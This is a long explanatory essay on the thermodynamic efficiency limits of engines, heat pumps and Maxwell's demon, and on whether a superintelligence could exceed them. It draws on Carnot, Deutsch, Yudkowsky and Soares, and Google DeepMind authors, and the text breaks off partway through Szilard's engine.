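# Physical limits on the efficiency of machines, and whether greater intelligence could exceed them

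## What an efficiency limit is, and why it does not depend on the designer

An efficiency limit is the largest share of an energy supply that a machine can turn into something useful, such as motion, electricity, light or warmth. The best known limit applies to steam engines and other heat engines and dates from the 1820s. Physicists have since worked out others for refrigerators, solar cells, wind turbines and computers. Some limits follow from physical law and hold for every possible machine, including those nobody has thought of yet. Others hold only for one family of designs, or only until someone finds a better material. The difference matters for predicting what a superintelligence could achieve as an engineer. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds expert humans, including large groups of them, at almost every intellectual task.

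In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked, in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*, whether improvements to the steam engine had "an assignable limit" or could go on indefinitely. He complained that engineers of his day understood very little of the theory of their engines and improved them almost by chance. He sought and found an answer that covered "all imaginable heat-engines", whatever substance they used and however they worked.

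### Energy, entropy and the two laws

The first law of thermodynamics is the conservation of energy. Machines convert energy from one form to another and never create or destroy any. If an engine takes in 100 joules of heat, then 100 joules must come out again, partly as motion and partly as heat in the exhaust and the cooling water. Energy efficiency is the useful energy out divided by the energy in, so it cannot exceed 100% as long as the count includes every input. (People often leave out free inputs such as the warmth of outdoor air, and then the figure can pass 100%, as it does for heat pumps.)

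Conservation of energy alone would allow a ship to draw heat out of the sea, use it to drive its propeller and leave colder water behind. The physicist Michael Fowler, in *The Laws of Thermodynamics and Limits on Engine Efficiency*, uses this ship to show why physics needs a second law. He stresses that the second law cannot be deduced from the first and that both rest on experiment and observation. In its oldest wording, the second law says that heat never passes from a colder body to a warmer one unless something else supplies energy. Lord Kelvin's wording, which is closer to engineering, says that no engine working in a cycle can take heat from a single source and turn all of it into work with no other effect. The two statements are equivalent, since a machine that broke either one could drive a second machine that broke the other.

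The second law can also be stated in terms of entropy, a quantity that the German physicist Rudolf Clausius named in 1865 in *Concerning Several Conveniently Applicable Forms for the Main Equations*. When a body at absolute temperature T (measured in kelvins from absolute zero; water freezes at 273 K) takes in a small amount of heat Q, its entropy rises by Q/T. A given amount of heat therefore changes the entropy of a cold body more than that of a hot one. Suppose 600 joules flow from a large body at 600 K to another at 300 K. The hot body loses 1 joule per kelvin of entropy and the cold one gains 2, so the total rises by 1. If the same heat flowed back unaided, the total would fall by 1, and nobody has ever seen that happen.

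In modern physics, entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system's atoms fit what an observer knows about it. Energy has far more ways to be spread out than to be concentrated, so isolated systems tend towards the spread-out states. The second law is therefore statistical, meaning that the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall on average. Clausius applied the first and second laws to the universe, stating that its energy stays constant and its entropy tends towards a maximum.

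### Carnot's theorem

A heat engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and passes the rest to something cold. Carnot's theorem limits the fraction of the heat that can become work. Its proof depends on the reversible engine, which can run backwards with every flow of heat and work reversed in direction but unchanged in size. When it runs backwards, it consumes as much work as it produces running forwards and pumps heat from cold to hot, as a refrigerator does.

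Carnot described such an engine, a gas in a cylinder with a piston. The gas first expands while it touches the hot body, drawing in heat. It then expands further in isolation until it has cooled to the temperature of the cold body. Next, the piston compresses the gas, first while it touches the cold body and gives up heat, and then in isolation until it is as hot as at the start. Two bodies at different temperatures never touch, because heat that leaks from hot to cold does no work, and Carnot counted every such leak as a loss. He knew that heat needs some temperature difference to flow, but the difference can be arbitrarily small, so a real engine can in principle come as close to the ideal as one likes if it runs slowly enough.

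Now suppose that an inventor claims to have a better engine. Let the reversible engine take 100 joules from the hot body, do 50 joules of work and pass 50 joules to the cold body. The inventor's engine, working between the same two bodies, supposedly needs only 80 joules of heat for the same 50 joules of work and passes on 30. The test is to let the new engine drive the reversible one backwards:

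| Joules per cycle | Hot body | Work | Cold body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor's engine, forwards | loses 80 | produces 50 | gains 30 |
| Reversible engine, backwards | gains 100 | consumes 50 | loses 50 |
| Both together | gains 20 | none | loses 20 |

The reversible engine uses all the work that the new engine produces, so the pair exchanges only heat with its surroundings. Both engines end the cycle in the state they started in, yet 20 joules have moved from the cold body to the hot one with no work spent. The second law rules this out, so the inventor's engine cannot exist. The same argument holds for any reversible engine with efficiency η and any new engine with a higher efficiency η′. Each joule of work that passes between them moves 1/η − 1/η′ joules of heat from the cold body to the hot one, and this amount is positive because η′ is larger than η.

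Rudolf Clausius gave essentially this version of the proof in *On the Moving Force of Heat* in 1850. Carnot's own argument was similar but ended in perpetual motion, and it rested on a mistaken theory of heat. He thought heat was a fluid, caloric, that passes through an engine undiminished, the way water passes over a mill wheel. As *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) recounts, Clausius split Carnot's principle into two parts and used the modified version to define entropy. He dropped the assumption that heat is conserved but kept the claim that the greatest possible work depends only on the two temperatures and the amount of heat.

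Fowler couples the engines slightly differently. He scales the better engine so that it releases exactly as much heat into the cold body as the reversed engine removes. The cold body then has no net gain or loss of heat, and the two engines together produce work solely by cooling the hot body. Like the ship on the sea, this contradicts Kelvin's wording of the second law instead of Clausius's.

The proof so far says only that nothing beats a reversible engine. Entropy supplies the number. Say the engine takes heat Q_h from a body at temperature T_h and passes Q_c to a body at T_c. It returns to its starting state after each cycle, so its own entropy does not change. The hot body loses Q_h/T_h and the cold body gains Q_c/T_c. The total must not fall, so Q_c has to be at least Q_h × T_c/T_h, and whatever the engine passes to the cold body it cannot turn into work. The efficiency is then at most

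1 − T_c/T_h,

which is the Carnot limit. With the hot body at 600 K and the cold one at 300 K it comes to 50%, the figure for the reversible engine in the table.

The formula also shows that a given amount of heat can yield more work when the same temperature drop occurs at lower temperatures. At most 13.4% of the heat can become work in a drop from 100 to 50°C, compared with 15.5% in a drop from 50 to 0°C. Carnot, who compared heat to a waterfall with the temperature difference as its height, did not know which of these drops would yield more.

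The argument considers only the heat entering the inventor's engine and the heat and work leaving it. The engine could contain pistons, a turbine, a crystal that turns heat straight into current, or a mechanism too intricate for any human to follow, and the sum in the table would be the same. Fowler concludes that "no amount of machine design" will beat the Carnot cycle, and adds that the low limits shocked nineteenth-century engineers. A more intelligent designer would change the mechanism inside the engine, which the proof does not depend on.

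The theorem holds only under certain conditions, though, and a good designer can change some of them. The engine must return to its starting state, since otherwise it could be running down a hidden store such as a tank of compressed gas. Heat must enter at one temperature and leave at another, and there must be no other supply of energy. A hotter source or a colder place to dump waste heat raises the limit. A designer can also avoid making heat in the first place. A fuel cell turns the chemical energy of hydrogen directly into electricity, so the Carnot formula for heat does not apply to it, although the second law still sets a different limit. Much of the confusion about "beating Carnot" probably arises because designers can change the inputs, even though no engine can exceed the Carnot limit for the inputs it is given.

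### How the description of the source changes the ceiling

If a heat source stays at 1,800 K however much heat it gives up, and its surroundings are at 300 K, the Carnot limit is 1 − 300/1,800, or 83%. Of every 100 joules of heat an engine takes from the source, at least 16.7 must go to the surroundings.

Few real heat sources stay at one temperature. The hot gas from a burner arrives at 1,800 K and cools as it gives up its heat, until it is barely warmer than the air outside. We can calculate the most work available by imagining a long series of tiny Carnot engines, each taking a small amount of heat at whatever temperature the gas has reached. *Work Output and Efficiency at Maximum Power of Linear Irreversible Heat Engines* (2013) sets up the problem this way. The first engine can turn 83% of the heat it takes into work. This share falls to 67% when the gas has cooled to 900 K, 25% at 400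 K, and zero at 300 K.

If the gas needs the same amount of heat per degree throughout (a simplification, but not a bad one), adding up the slivers gives an overall ceiling of

1 − T_c ln(T_h/T_c)/(T_h − T_c),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a stream that cools from 1,800 K to 300 K this is 1 − 300 × 1.792/1,500, about 64%. *Efficiency at optimal work from finite reservoirs* (2014) derives the same expression in a different notation, and shows that when the two temperatures lie close together the ceiling comes to about half the Carnot limit. Hot water at 360 K is an example. Treated as a source of constant temperature it would allow 16.7%, but a stream of it that cools to 300 K allows only 8.8%.

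So the same starting temperature gives a limit of 83% or 64%, depending on what the source is. Each limit holds for every engine that uses that source. The 64% limit does not apply to the fuel that heated the gas, because the fuel could be used differently, such as in a fuel cell. Quoted efficiency limits often don't specify the source, and a machine that seems to have exceeded one may have had a different source.

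### Exergy, and what is wrong with an electric heater

Engineers account for this with exergy, the most work that a supply of energy could yield given the temperature and composition of the surroundings. Electricity is all exergy, since an ideal motor could turn all of it into work. Exergy makes up 83% of the heat from the steady source at 1,800 K and 64% of the heat in the cooling stream. A power station that releases its waste heat at a steady 41 °C on a 25 °C day throws away a great deal of energy, but only about 5% of that heat is exergy.

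Exergy efficiency is the exergy delivered divided by the exergy supplied. Its maximum is 100% for every device, so an engine that converts 83% of the heat from the steady source into work and an engine that converts 64% of the heat from the stream both have an exergy efficiency of 100%. Energy is always conserved, but any process that increases total entropy destroys exergy, in an amount equal to the temperature of the surroundings multiplied by the entropy created.

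Energy efficiency and exergy efficiency can differ widely, as heating a room shows. Suppose the room is at 293 K (20 °C) and the air outside is at 273 K (0 °C). An electric heater turns each joule of electricity into one joule of heat, so its energy efficiency is 100%, and by that measure nobody could improve it. But at these temperatures a joule of heat contains only 1 − 273/293, or about 0.07, joules of exergy, so the heater's exergy efficiency is about 7%. The heater creates 1/293 joules per kelvin of entropy for each joule of electricity, and multiplying that by the outside temperature of 273 K gives the exergy lost, about 0.93 joules.

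A heat pump does the same job by running a refrigeration cycle with the outdoors in place of the food compartment. Do the Math's *Heat Pumps Work Miracles* explains that this doesn't cheat nature, because the pump moves existing heat rather than creating it. The maximum is the reciprocal of the Carnot limit, T_h/(T_h − T_c), which for this room is 293/20, or 14.7 units of heat per unit of work. About 13.7 of those units come from the cold air outside.

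Real heat pumps deliver about 4 units of heat per unit of electricity. Green Building Advisor's *How to Spot Misleading Electric Heating Efficiency Claims* gives roughly that ratio for the pump in its writer's house, though this is a rated value, not a measurement over a winter.

| Device, room at 293 K and outdoors at 273 K | Heat per unit of electricity | Energy efficiency | Exergy efficiency |
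|---|---|---|---|
| Electric heater | 1 | 100% | 7% |
| Typical heat pump | about 4 | about 400% | about 27% |
| Ideal heat pump | 14.7 | 1,470% | 100% |

Other calculations give a similar ranking. Dillon, Dzombak and Antonopoulos (2019), in *Exergy Analysis of Heating Options for Buildings in the Pacific Northwest*, put electric resistance heating at 13%, heat pumps that draw heat from outdoor air at 30% and heat pumps that draw heat from the ground at 40%. Their figure for the heater is nearly twice the 7% above, but such figures depend on the temperatures assumed. For example, counting the heater's output as warm air at 313 K instead of heat in a room at 293 K would raise 7% to 13%.

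The difference affects the cost of heating. In a worked problem from Purdue University, Wassgren considers a building that needs 70,000 kilojoules of heat an hour, with electricity at 8.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Resistance heating costs $39.67 a day. The heat pump in the problem supplies the same heat for about $11 a day, and an ideal heat pump working between the same temperatures would do it for about $3.40. Someone who looked only at energy efficiency would think the resistance heater was perfect, because it turns all of its electricity into heat.

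### Universal, design-class and practical limits

The heat pump's ceiling of 14.7 is a universal limit. It follows from physical law and holds for every device with the same inputs and outputs. Here the inputs are work and outdoor air at 273 K, and the output is heat at 293 K.

A design-class limit holds only for devices of a stated kind. For example, solar cells with one light-absorbing material have such a limit, but a cell that stacks several materials can exceed it without violating the laws of physics. People often quote design-class limits as if they were universal, so a later machine that exceeds one appears to have broken a law of nature.

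Practical limits come from known materials, manufacturing, cost or the speed that the user requires. A heat pump's refrigerant, for example, must be colder than the outdoor air to absorb heat and hotter than the room to release it. The smaller these temperature gaps are, the larger and more expensive the heat exchangers must be. Suppose an affordable pump needs its refrigerant at 263 K on the outdoor side and 313 K on the indoor side. Even a flawless cycle between those temperatures would deliver only 313/50, or about 6.3 units of heat per unit of work, and friction in the compressor reduces this further. Cheaper heat exchangers would make smaller gaps affordable and so raise the 6.3, but they would not change the limit of 14.7.

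Universal limits are useful for forecasting because one can calculate them without knowing what anybody will invent. Cullen makes this argument for energy policy in a University of Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Engineering fundamentals of energy efficiency*. He argues that surveys of efficiency measures cover only known technology under current economic conditions, whereas theoretical and practical limits "do not vary with time" and so apply to designs that nobody has discovered yet. Cullen and Allwood (2010) apply the idea to the world's engines, burners and motors in *Theoretical efficiency limits for energy conversion devices*. The claim seems right for theoretical limits, but for practical limits it depends on how they are defined. Cullen's practical limits come from engineering models of things like building insulation and car weight, and may well be stable for decades. A limit that comes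 from today's alloys or prices lasts only until those change.

Greater intelligence here means greater skill at finding designs and getting them built. A more intelligent designer could test more candidates, predict their behaviour better, invent new materials and plan the factories to make them. It could not create extra energy or suspend a physical law. Greater intelligence can push back practical limits and get around a design-class limit by choosing another kind of design, but it can only approach a universal limit. Better compressors and heat exchangers, whoever or whatever invents them, could raise the heat pump's coefficient of performance from 4 some way towards 14.7, but a value of 15 between the same two temperatures would violate the second law.

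## The main answers to the question, and who gives them

No prominent writer on superintelligence appears to claim that it could build a heat pump that exceeds the efficiency limit set by the second law of thermodynamics. Writers disagree about how much a designer could gain within the physical limits, and about whether physicists have placed those limits correctly. Some expect a superintelligence to build better versions of familiar machines. Others think today's technology falls so far short of the physical limits that they would hardly hold a superintelligence back. And some stress how often people have mistaken an obstacle for a law of nature. These positions overlap, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, has given arguments for two of them.

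### A better designer can only approach the limits

The Carnot limit would apply to an engine designed by a superintelligence just as it does to a car engine. The superintelligence would also need an energy industry to draw energy from sunlight, wind, fuels, uranium, the heat of the earth or the tides, and to carry it to its machines as fuel, electric current or beams of light. Human engineers have thought about all of these. A superintelligence might get fusion reactors or superconducting cables to work where people have struggled, but on this view an engineer who visited its power stations would recognise most of what was there.

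This answer makes two claims, that the physical limits on efficiency will not change and that the machines working within them will look familiar. Carnot's theorem supports only the first. It holds whatever is inside the engine, so it gives no reason to expect one mechanism rather than another. Much of the argument for familiar machines comes from chess.

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in less than a day by playing against itself, without studying any human games. It went on to beat Stockfish, then the leading chess program, though it lost 24 of 1,200 games. AlphaZero mostly rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and when researchers examined its neural network, they found quantities much like those that human players keep track of, such as which side has more pieces left. Experts can follow most of its moves.

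Chess also gives a rough idea of how far skill can make up for a bad start. Players measure strength in Elo points, and a grandmaster has about 2,500 while AlphaZero has perhaps 3,500. By one estimate, a pawn is worth about 200 points. If so, a queen is worth about 2,000, and AlphaZero without its queen would play at about 1,500 and lose to any grandmaster. This extrapolates a long way from single pawns, and a program that had practised playing without a queen would probably do better. In engineering, the equivalent of a missing queen is a poor source of energy. Even a perfect engine running on a stream of water at 360 K turns at most 8.8% of the heat into work, a smaller share than an ordinary car engine gets from petrol.

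The board game Go fits this view less well. Professionals used to think it a mistake to invade a corner very early, but many now do it because Go programs did. People have since beaten top Go programs without a handicap, but only by copying the play of another program that researchers had trained to find the top programs' weaknesses. Tic-tac-toe is at the other extreme, because anyone who has learned the game can force a draw against any opponent, however intelligent. It seems that the more a game leaves to discover, the more a superhuman player will surprise people. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, similarly says that an agent's strategies are harder to foresee in richer domains. It adds that every game and every computer is part of a very complicated real world.

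In the *Full Transcript* of his interview on the Bankless podcast, Yudkowsky says that anyone who overrules a move by the chess program Stockfish will do worse, although the move may not be the best one possible. He says a superintelligence would have that advantage over all of humanity at everything, whereas Stockfish has it only on "a very narrow board". He calls this efficiency, but he means efficiency relative to people. A heat engine whose design no human could improve might be close to the Carnot limit or far below it.

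The maximum efficiency for a given energy source and surroundings is settled, and greater intelligence will not raise it. Within that limit, there is probably a great deal of room to find better materials, shapes and processes, and a designer with enormous resources has no reason to keep using steam turbines if something better exists. The limits therefore seem more certain than the prediction that such a designer would use familiar machines.

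Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, applies thermodynamics to superintelligence itself. In his essay *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025), he imagines the carmakers of 1925 investing heavily in a race to build a car that needs no fuel, and wonders whether today's spending on superintelligence is the modern equivalent. He has no doubt that AI will transform the world as much as the car did, but he finds the promise of superintelligence as silly as that of perpetual motion. In a footnote, he narrows his target to a "superintelligence singularity", which usually means a runaway process in which AI systems improve themselves ever faster.

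So far this is only an analogy, because a fuelless car would violate the conservation of energy, whereas Lawrence does not yet have a law that a superintelligence would violate. He is looking for one in the connection between information and entropy, partly inspired by Maxwell's demon, an imagined being whose intelligence seems to let it violate the second law of thermodynamics. He says the mathematics is far from its goal and expects it to contain mistakes. Even if he finds a law against runaway self-improvement, it would not obviously rule out a machine that designs better turbines than people do.

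Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, take the prospect of superintelligence much more seriously in *From AGI to ASI*, but still think it would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. To count as a superintelligence by their standard, a system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and should take perhaps a tenth of the time. They list six kinds of limit that would apply even to such a system. The table adds an example of each from energy engineering.

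| Kind of limit | What it includes | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light; Landauer's limit, the least heat released when a computer erases a bit; maximum speeds and densities of computation | No heat engine exceeds the Carnot limit |
| Real time | Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately run at the world's own pace | A test of how an alloy ages in a furnace can take years |
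| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible, and building the others takes time, energy and materials | A new kind of power station needs factories to make its parts |
| Ignorance, observation and control | Knowledge is incomplete and measurements have finite precision | Nobody can track every eddy in a stream of burning gas |
| Complexity | Some problems need impractical amounts of computation, at least in the worst case | Finding the very best design may take too long, though a good one may not |
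| Logic | Some questions have no answer that any computation could reach | Little direct bearing on engines |

Genewein and colleagues add that it is hard to tell from such limits whether a superintelligence could perform a particular feat, such as curing ageing, simulating a full human brain, or restoring the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times. Energy efficiency is a partial exception, because its limits are specific numbers. An engine that takes in heat at 600 K and releases it to surroundings at 300 K cannot be more than 50% efficient. But thermodynamics does not determine whether anyone could build a 49% efficient engine out of real materials, or how slowly it would run. Genewein and colleagues compare the mathematical theory of ideal intelligence to thermodynamics, and say that neither immediately shows how to build a working machine.

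The need for experiments is probably the most important of these limits in practice, since it applies even where the physics is fully known. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* explains why, using molecular machines as an example. The standard model of particle physics may well describe every detail of a working nanobot, but nobody can use it to simulate anything that large. Engineers rely instead on approximate models that they check against experiments. Chip designers can predict how chips will behave because the components are extremely regular, but nanomachines have no such components yet. The same reasoning suggests that a superintelligence would still need experiments to develop a fusion reactor, though perhaps far fewer than people do. It would start from known ways of confining hot plasma, run imperfect simulations and choose its experiments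 well.

### The limits hold, but present technology is far below them

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, do not dispute the laws of physics. In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*, they argue that physics permits far more than people or evolution have achieved, so a superintelligence could become enormously powerful without breaking any law. They also write there that the book itself answers the objection that even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics.

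Their best known example concerns the speed of thought. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?* they compare transistors, which can switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which they say fire at most about a hundred times a second. Taking one billion for the transistor, the ratio is

1,000,000,000 / 100 = 10,000,000.

They then suppose that a computer needs 1,000 transistor operations in sequence to do the work of one neuron firing. On that assumption, an AI on existing hardware could think 10,000 times faster than a person.

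Yudkowsky and Soares intend the 1,000 steps per pulse as a generous allowance. They picture hundreds of transistors that record how strongly one neuron is firing, all changing state 1,000 times in a row for each pulse. Their calculation leaves out the work of determining whether the neuron fires. They say scientists have no agreed figure for that work, but Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it took well over a thousand sequential steps, because brains do most of their work in parallel. They also say they are not predicting how much computation it takes to simulate a neuron down to its chemistry. If each firing needed 100,000 sequential steps instead of 1,000, the advantage would drop from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 100, which would still be large.

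But this compares speed, not energy use. A computer that thought 10,000 times faster than a person on a million times the power would use 100 times as much energy per thought. The argument is a reason to think that a superintelligence could design machines quickly, but it doesn't show how far those machines, or the computer itself, are from their energy limits. Estimates of how much more efficient computing could become differ by many orders of magnitude, and some writers think the brain is already close to the limits on its own efficiency.

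In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat living things as proof that remarkable machines are possible. Algae, for example, are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double their numbers in less than a day. But they think organisms are nowhere near the theoretical limits of energy efficiency and material strength. Proteins keep their folded shape mainly through weak attractions between molecules. These are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond, and potentially hundreds or thousands of times weaker.

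They blame this shortfall on the way evolution searches. Natural selection is slow. Even a mutation that gives its bearers 3% more offspring, a large advantage, takes on average 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Natural selection also has to start from what already exists, and it rarely makes several changes together when each would be useless alone. The nerve between a giraffe's brain and its larynx runs down the neck, loops around the aorta and comes back up, a route of about fifteen feet. The route was direct in fish, which have no neck, and natural selection never rerouted it as necks grew longer.

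The giraffe is good evidence that a designer who plans ahead can reach designs that evolution cannot. It is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could add to human engineering, because engineers already plan ahead, start again from scratch and change many parts at once. A superintelligence would have to outdo them in other ways, such as testing more designs or predicting the behaviour of materials better. The size of the gain would depend on how good the existing machine is.

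Yudkowsky and Soares also defend the use of physical limits to forecast technology. Their example is a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that, at 100 atoms per bit, all the books in the world would fit into a cube one two-hundredth of an inch (0.127 mm) wide. That is about 10¹⁵ bits. They note that a modern 2-terabyte memory card holds 17.6 trillion bits, 57 times fewer, in a storage element 0.6 mm across, and they describe this as within three orders of magnitude of Feynman's figure. If the storage element is a cube, it has about 105 times the volume of Feynman's, so the card stores about 6,000 times less in the same space, and the gap is closer to four orders of magnitude. That is still impressive for an estimate made in the age of vacuum tubes, but a calculation of what physics allows doesn't show when engineers will achieve it. Yudkowsky and Soares concede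 that physical possibility doesn't prove engineers will succeed, and that miniaturisation has slowed down lately.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident about the long run. In the final part of their story, a superintelligence pushes its technology as far as physics permits. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* they say the particular technologies are guesses, but call the closeness to the physical limits "an easier call". Their guesses include lifting hydrogen out of stars to fuse it in reactors that capture almost all of the energy, and boiling the oceans as coolant. Even at the limits of technology, the machines in the story produce waste heat, as the second law requires. Yudkowsky and Soares add that it does not really matter how close to the limits a superintelligence gets, because their warning requires only a large advantage over humanity, which a machine can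 have while wasting most of its fuel.

For efficiency, the distance to the physical limit does matter, and it varies greatly between machines. In the earlier example, no design could be more than 3.7 times as efficient as the typical heat pump, whereas the limit is nearly 15 times the efficiency of a resistance heater in the same room. A machine with an exergy efficiency of 90% can improve by at most 11%. A tenfold improvement is possible only where the present machine delivers less than a tenth of the exergy that goes into it. A good electric motor could not improve by anything close to Yudkowsky and Soares's factor of 10,000.

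### What people call a limit may be only an obstacle

The physicist David Deutsch makes the most general case for optimism about what engineers can achieve. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that only the laws of physics limit how far humans can transform nature. His example is a simple fusion reactor. Nobody can build one yet, but physicists are confident that no law forbids it, so Deutsch concludes that only the knowledge is missing. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes his rule that any physical transformation "not forbidden by laws of nature is achievable, given the right knowledge", and notes that he does not claim anyone could travel faster than light.

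According to Deutsch, anything physics permits can be achieved with the right knowledge. This is a stronger claim than the tautology that people can do whatever they know how to do. Applied to engines, it implies that a practical limit, such as an alloy that melts at too low a temperature or a heat exchanger that costs too much, is temporary unless a law of physics rules out a solution.

Deutsch made the idea more exact in *Constructor Theory* (2012), which proposes to restate physics in terms of which transformations are possible and which are impossible. A constructor is anything that causes a transformation and remains able to cause it again, such as a heat engine working in a cycle. A task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a constructor could perform it or how well the constructor could keep its ability to do so. *Constructor Theory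 of Thermodynamics* (2016) uses the same test. By this test, exceeding the Carnot limit is impossible, but reaching it is possible because designers can in principle get as close to it as they like, even though nobody will ever build a perfect engine.

Deutsch also requires a task's description to include its energy sources and waste products. If a machine runs on a hidden battery and stops after its hundredth run, it was not a constructor after run 99, because the next run would leave it unable to do the job again. So it was not one after run 98 either, and so on back to the start. A machine whose task description lists charged batteries as an input can still be a constructor, but for a different task. This formalizes the condition in Carnot's theorem that an engine must return to its starting state.

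Deutsch uses a proposed perpetual motion machine to show why the distinction between laws and obstacles matters to an inventor. It is true both that the machine won't work because a certain axle exerts too little torque on a wheel, and that it won't work because it would violate a conservation law. An inventor who knew only about the axle could spend years modifying the machine. Deutsch puts the ceilings in the same place as people who expect a superintelligence to build familiar-looking power stations, but he expects no lasting barrier below those ceilings. His definition of what is possible does not mention cost or time, so a transformation can be possible in his sense and still take longer, or use more material, than anyone would accept.

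Some limits apply to only one kind of machine, so a different kind can exceed them without new physics, as in the earlier examples of fuel cells and stacked solar cells. A designer who knew more of the alternatives would find more ways around such limits. This is the least controversial sense in which greater intelligence could exceed a limit.

Yudkowsky raises a more radical possibility, that a superintelligence might find solutions we would not recognise even with the plans in front of us. He compares this to sending the plans for an air conditioner into the distant past, and gives the fullest version of the comparison in *strong uncontainability*. People in the tenth century who had to cool a house could suggest moving it somewhere cooler or leading a stream through the living room, but they would not think of an air conditioner. Even if the exact blueprint occurred to them, they would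 not expect it to work, because they did not know how the pressure of a gas relates to its temperature or how electricity can drive a compressor.

The example is more persuasive about mechanisms than about limits, because the air conditioner breaks no physical law. If the room is at 25 °C and the air outside is at 35 °C, each unit of work can remove at most 298/10, or about 30, units of heat from the room. That limit was the same in the tenth century, and real air conditioners stay far below it. Someone who knew the second law of thermodynamics could have calculated the limit without ever having heard of a compressor.

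Nobody in the tenth century knew the second law, and Yudkowsky's side can cite that. *strong uncontainability* asks why we should be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. *What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible* makes a similar argument from Newton's theory of gravity, which extensive observations supported until physicists found conditions in which it failed and Einstein replaced it. If a superintelligence found another such discrepancy, it might be able to do things we now believe impossible. This is a fair point about physics in general, but it doesn't identify a discrepancy or give any reason to expect one that would help an engine. New physics can also bring new prohibitions, such as the speed limit in Einstein's mechanics, which Newton's lacked.

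*strong uncontainability* also gives two arguments on the other side. The first is that chemists have observed the rules of chemistry very precisely and know how they follow from the behaviour of molecules, so it seems safe to say that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The second is based on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in so large a universe. Their absence would be even harder to explain if physics allowed faster-than-light travel. This is weak evidence against such travel, and it is much less relevant to the efficiency of engines.

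None of these writers argues that a machine could break the second law of thermodynamics, and the air conditioner obeys it. Deutsch wants to state the law exactly because he thinks physicists so far have only informal or approximate versions of it. The strongest claim any of these writers makes is that present physics may be incomplete, which leaves open the possibility of a surprise.

### Where the views part

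- Whether intelligence or information can do some of the work of an energy supply. Lawrence suspects that information and entropy are linked closely enough to restrict intelligence itself.
- How likely it is that a future theory would raise a ceiling. People who expect familiar machines think that the laws already known will almost certainly stand, while the air conditioner example appeals to laws that nobody has found yet.
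- Which of the efficiency limits that people quote apply to every machine, and which apply only to one family of designs.
- How far today's machines are from the universal limits. For energy, the claim that there is a great deal of room could be right about heating and wrong about large electric motors.
- Whether closing the gap is worth the cost. Deutsch's definition of the possible ignores this, and Yudkowsky and Soares predict technology close to the limits without working out what the last few percent would cost in speed or materials.
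- How much further computers can go. Their speed and energy use affect how fast a superintelligence could think and how much power it would need.
- How much a better search for designs gains in practice. Chess suggests refinements of what people already know and Go suggests some real surprises, but neither game requires anyone to wait years for the result of an experiment.

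## Whether intelligence itself can be turned into work

In an 1867 letter to his colleague Peter Guthrie Tait, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell described a being that seemed to break the second law of thermodynamics by knowledge and skill alone. He imagined a box of gas at a single temperature, with molecules moving at many different speeds and a wall across the middle. The being watches the molecules approach and works a small door in the wall, letting only fast ones through to the right and only slow ones to the left. The right half grows hotter and the left half colder, and if the door is light enough, this takes almost no work. A heat engine could then run on the temperature difference. Maxwell called it a "finite being", with faculties like ours but much sharper. Lord Kelvin later called it a demon, the name still used today.

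Maxwell's demon tests the claim that efficiency limits do not depend on the designer. The proof of Carnot's theorem assumes the second law of thermodynamics, but the demon is meant to break that law just by seeing more sharply and acting more quickly than we can. If it could succeed, a superintelligence with good enough sensors could run its machines on heat from the air, without fuel.

### Why a machine without a memory fails

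Perhaps a one-way door could do the demon's job without intelligence. In 1912 the Polish physicist Marian Smoluchowski analysed a machine of this kind, which Richard Feynman made famous in a lecture fifty years later. A tiny paddle wheel sits in a gas, and an axle connects it to a ratchet, a toothed wheel with a spring-loaded catch (the pawl) that lets it turn only one way. Molecules hit the paddles at random from both sides. The ratchet should allow only the forward turns, so the axle should turn steadily and could lift a weight.

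The machine fails because the pawl is warm too. Suppose a tooth needs energy ε to lift the pawl and move past it. Collisions with the paddles supply that much energy with probability about e^(−ε/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. But the pawl's own thermal motion supplies enough energy to lift it just as often, and then the wheel can slip back. If ε is 5kT, each of these events happens about once in 150 tries. A stiffer spring makes slips and forward steps rarer by the same factor, so no choice of spring helps.

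Cooling the pawl below the temperature of the gas does make the wheel turn. The device is then a heat engine running between the hot gas and the cold pawl, so the Carnot limit applies. Working molecular ratchets also need a source of energy. In 2007 the chemist David Leigh announced a light-driven ratchet that took ring-shaped molecules evenly divided between two sites and shifted them to a 70–30 split within minutes.

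### Szilard's one-molecule engine

The pawl keeps no record of what the wheel has done, whereas Maxwell's demon observes something and acts on it. In 1929 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard reduced the demon to a case simple enough to calculate, in which it has to learn only one fact per cycle. His engine is a box that contains a single molecule and sits in surroundings at temperature T. It works as follows:

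1. The demon slides a thin partition into the middle of the box, so the molecule is now in the left half or the right half.
2. The demon looks to see which half it is in. The answer is one bit of information.
3. It attaches a weight to the partition, on whichever side makes the weight rise when the molecule pushes.
4. The molecule strikes the partition again and again and drives it to the far end of the box, lifting the weight. The molecule loses a little energy at each stroke and regains it from the warm walls.
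5. The demon removes the partition, and the molecule has the whole box to itself again.

The pressure of one molecule in a volume V is kT/V. Adding up the work as the volume doubles gives

W = kT ln 2,

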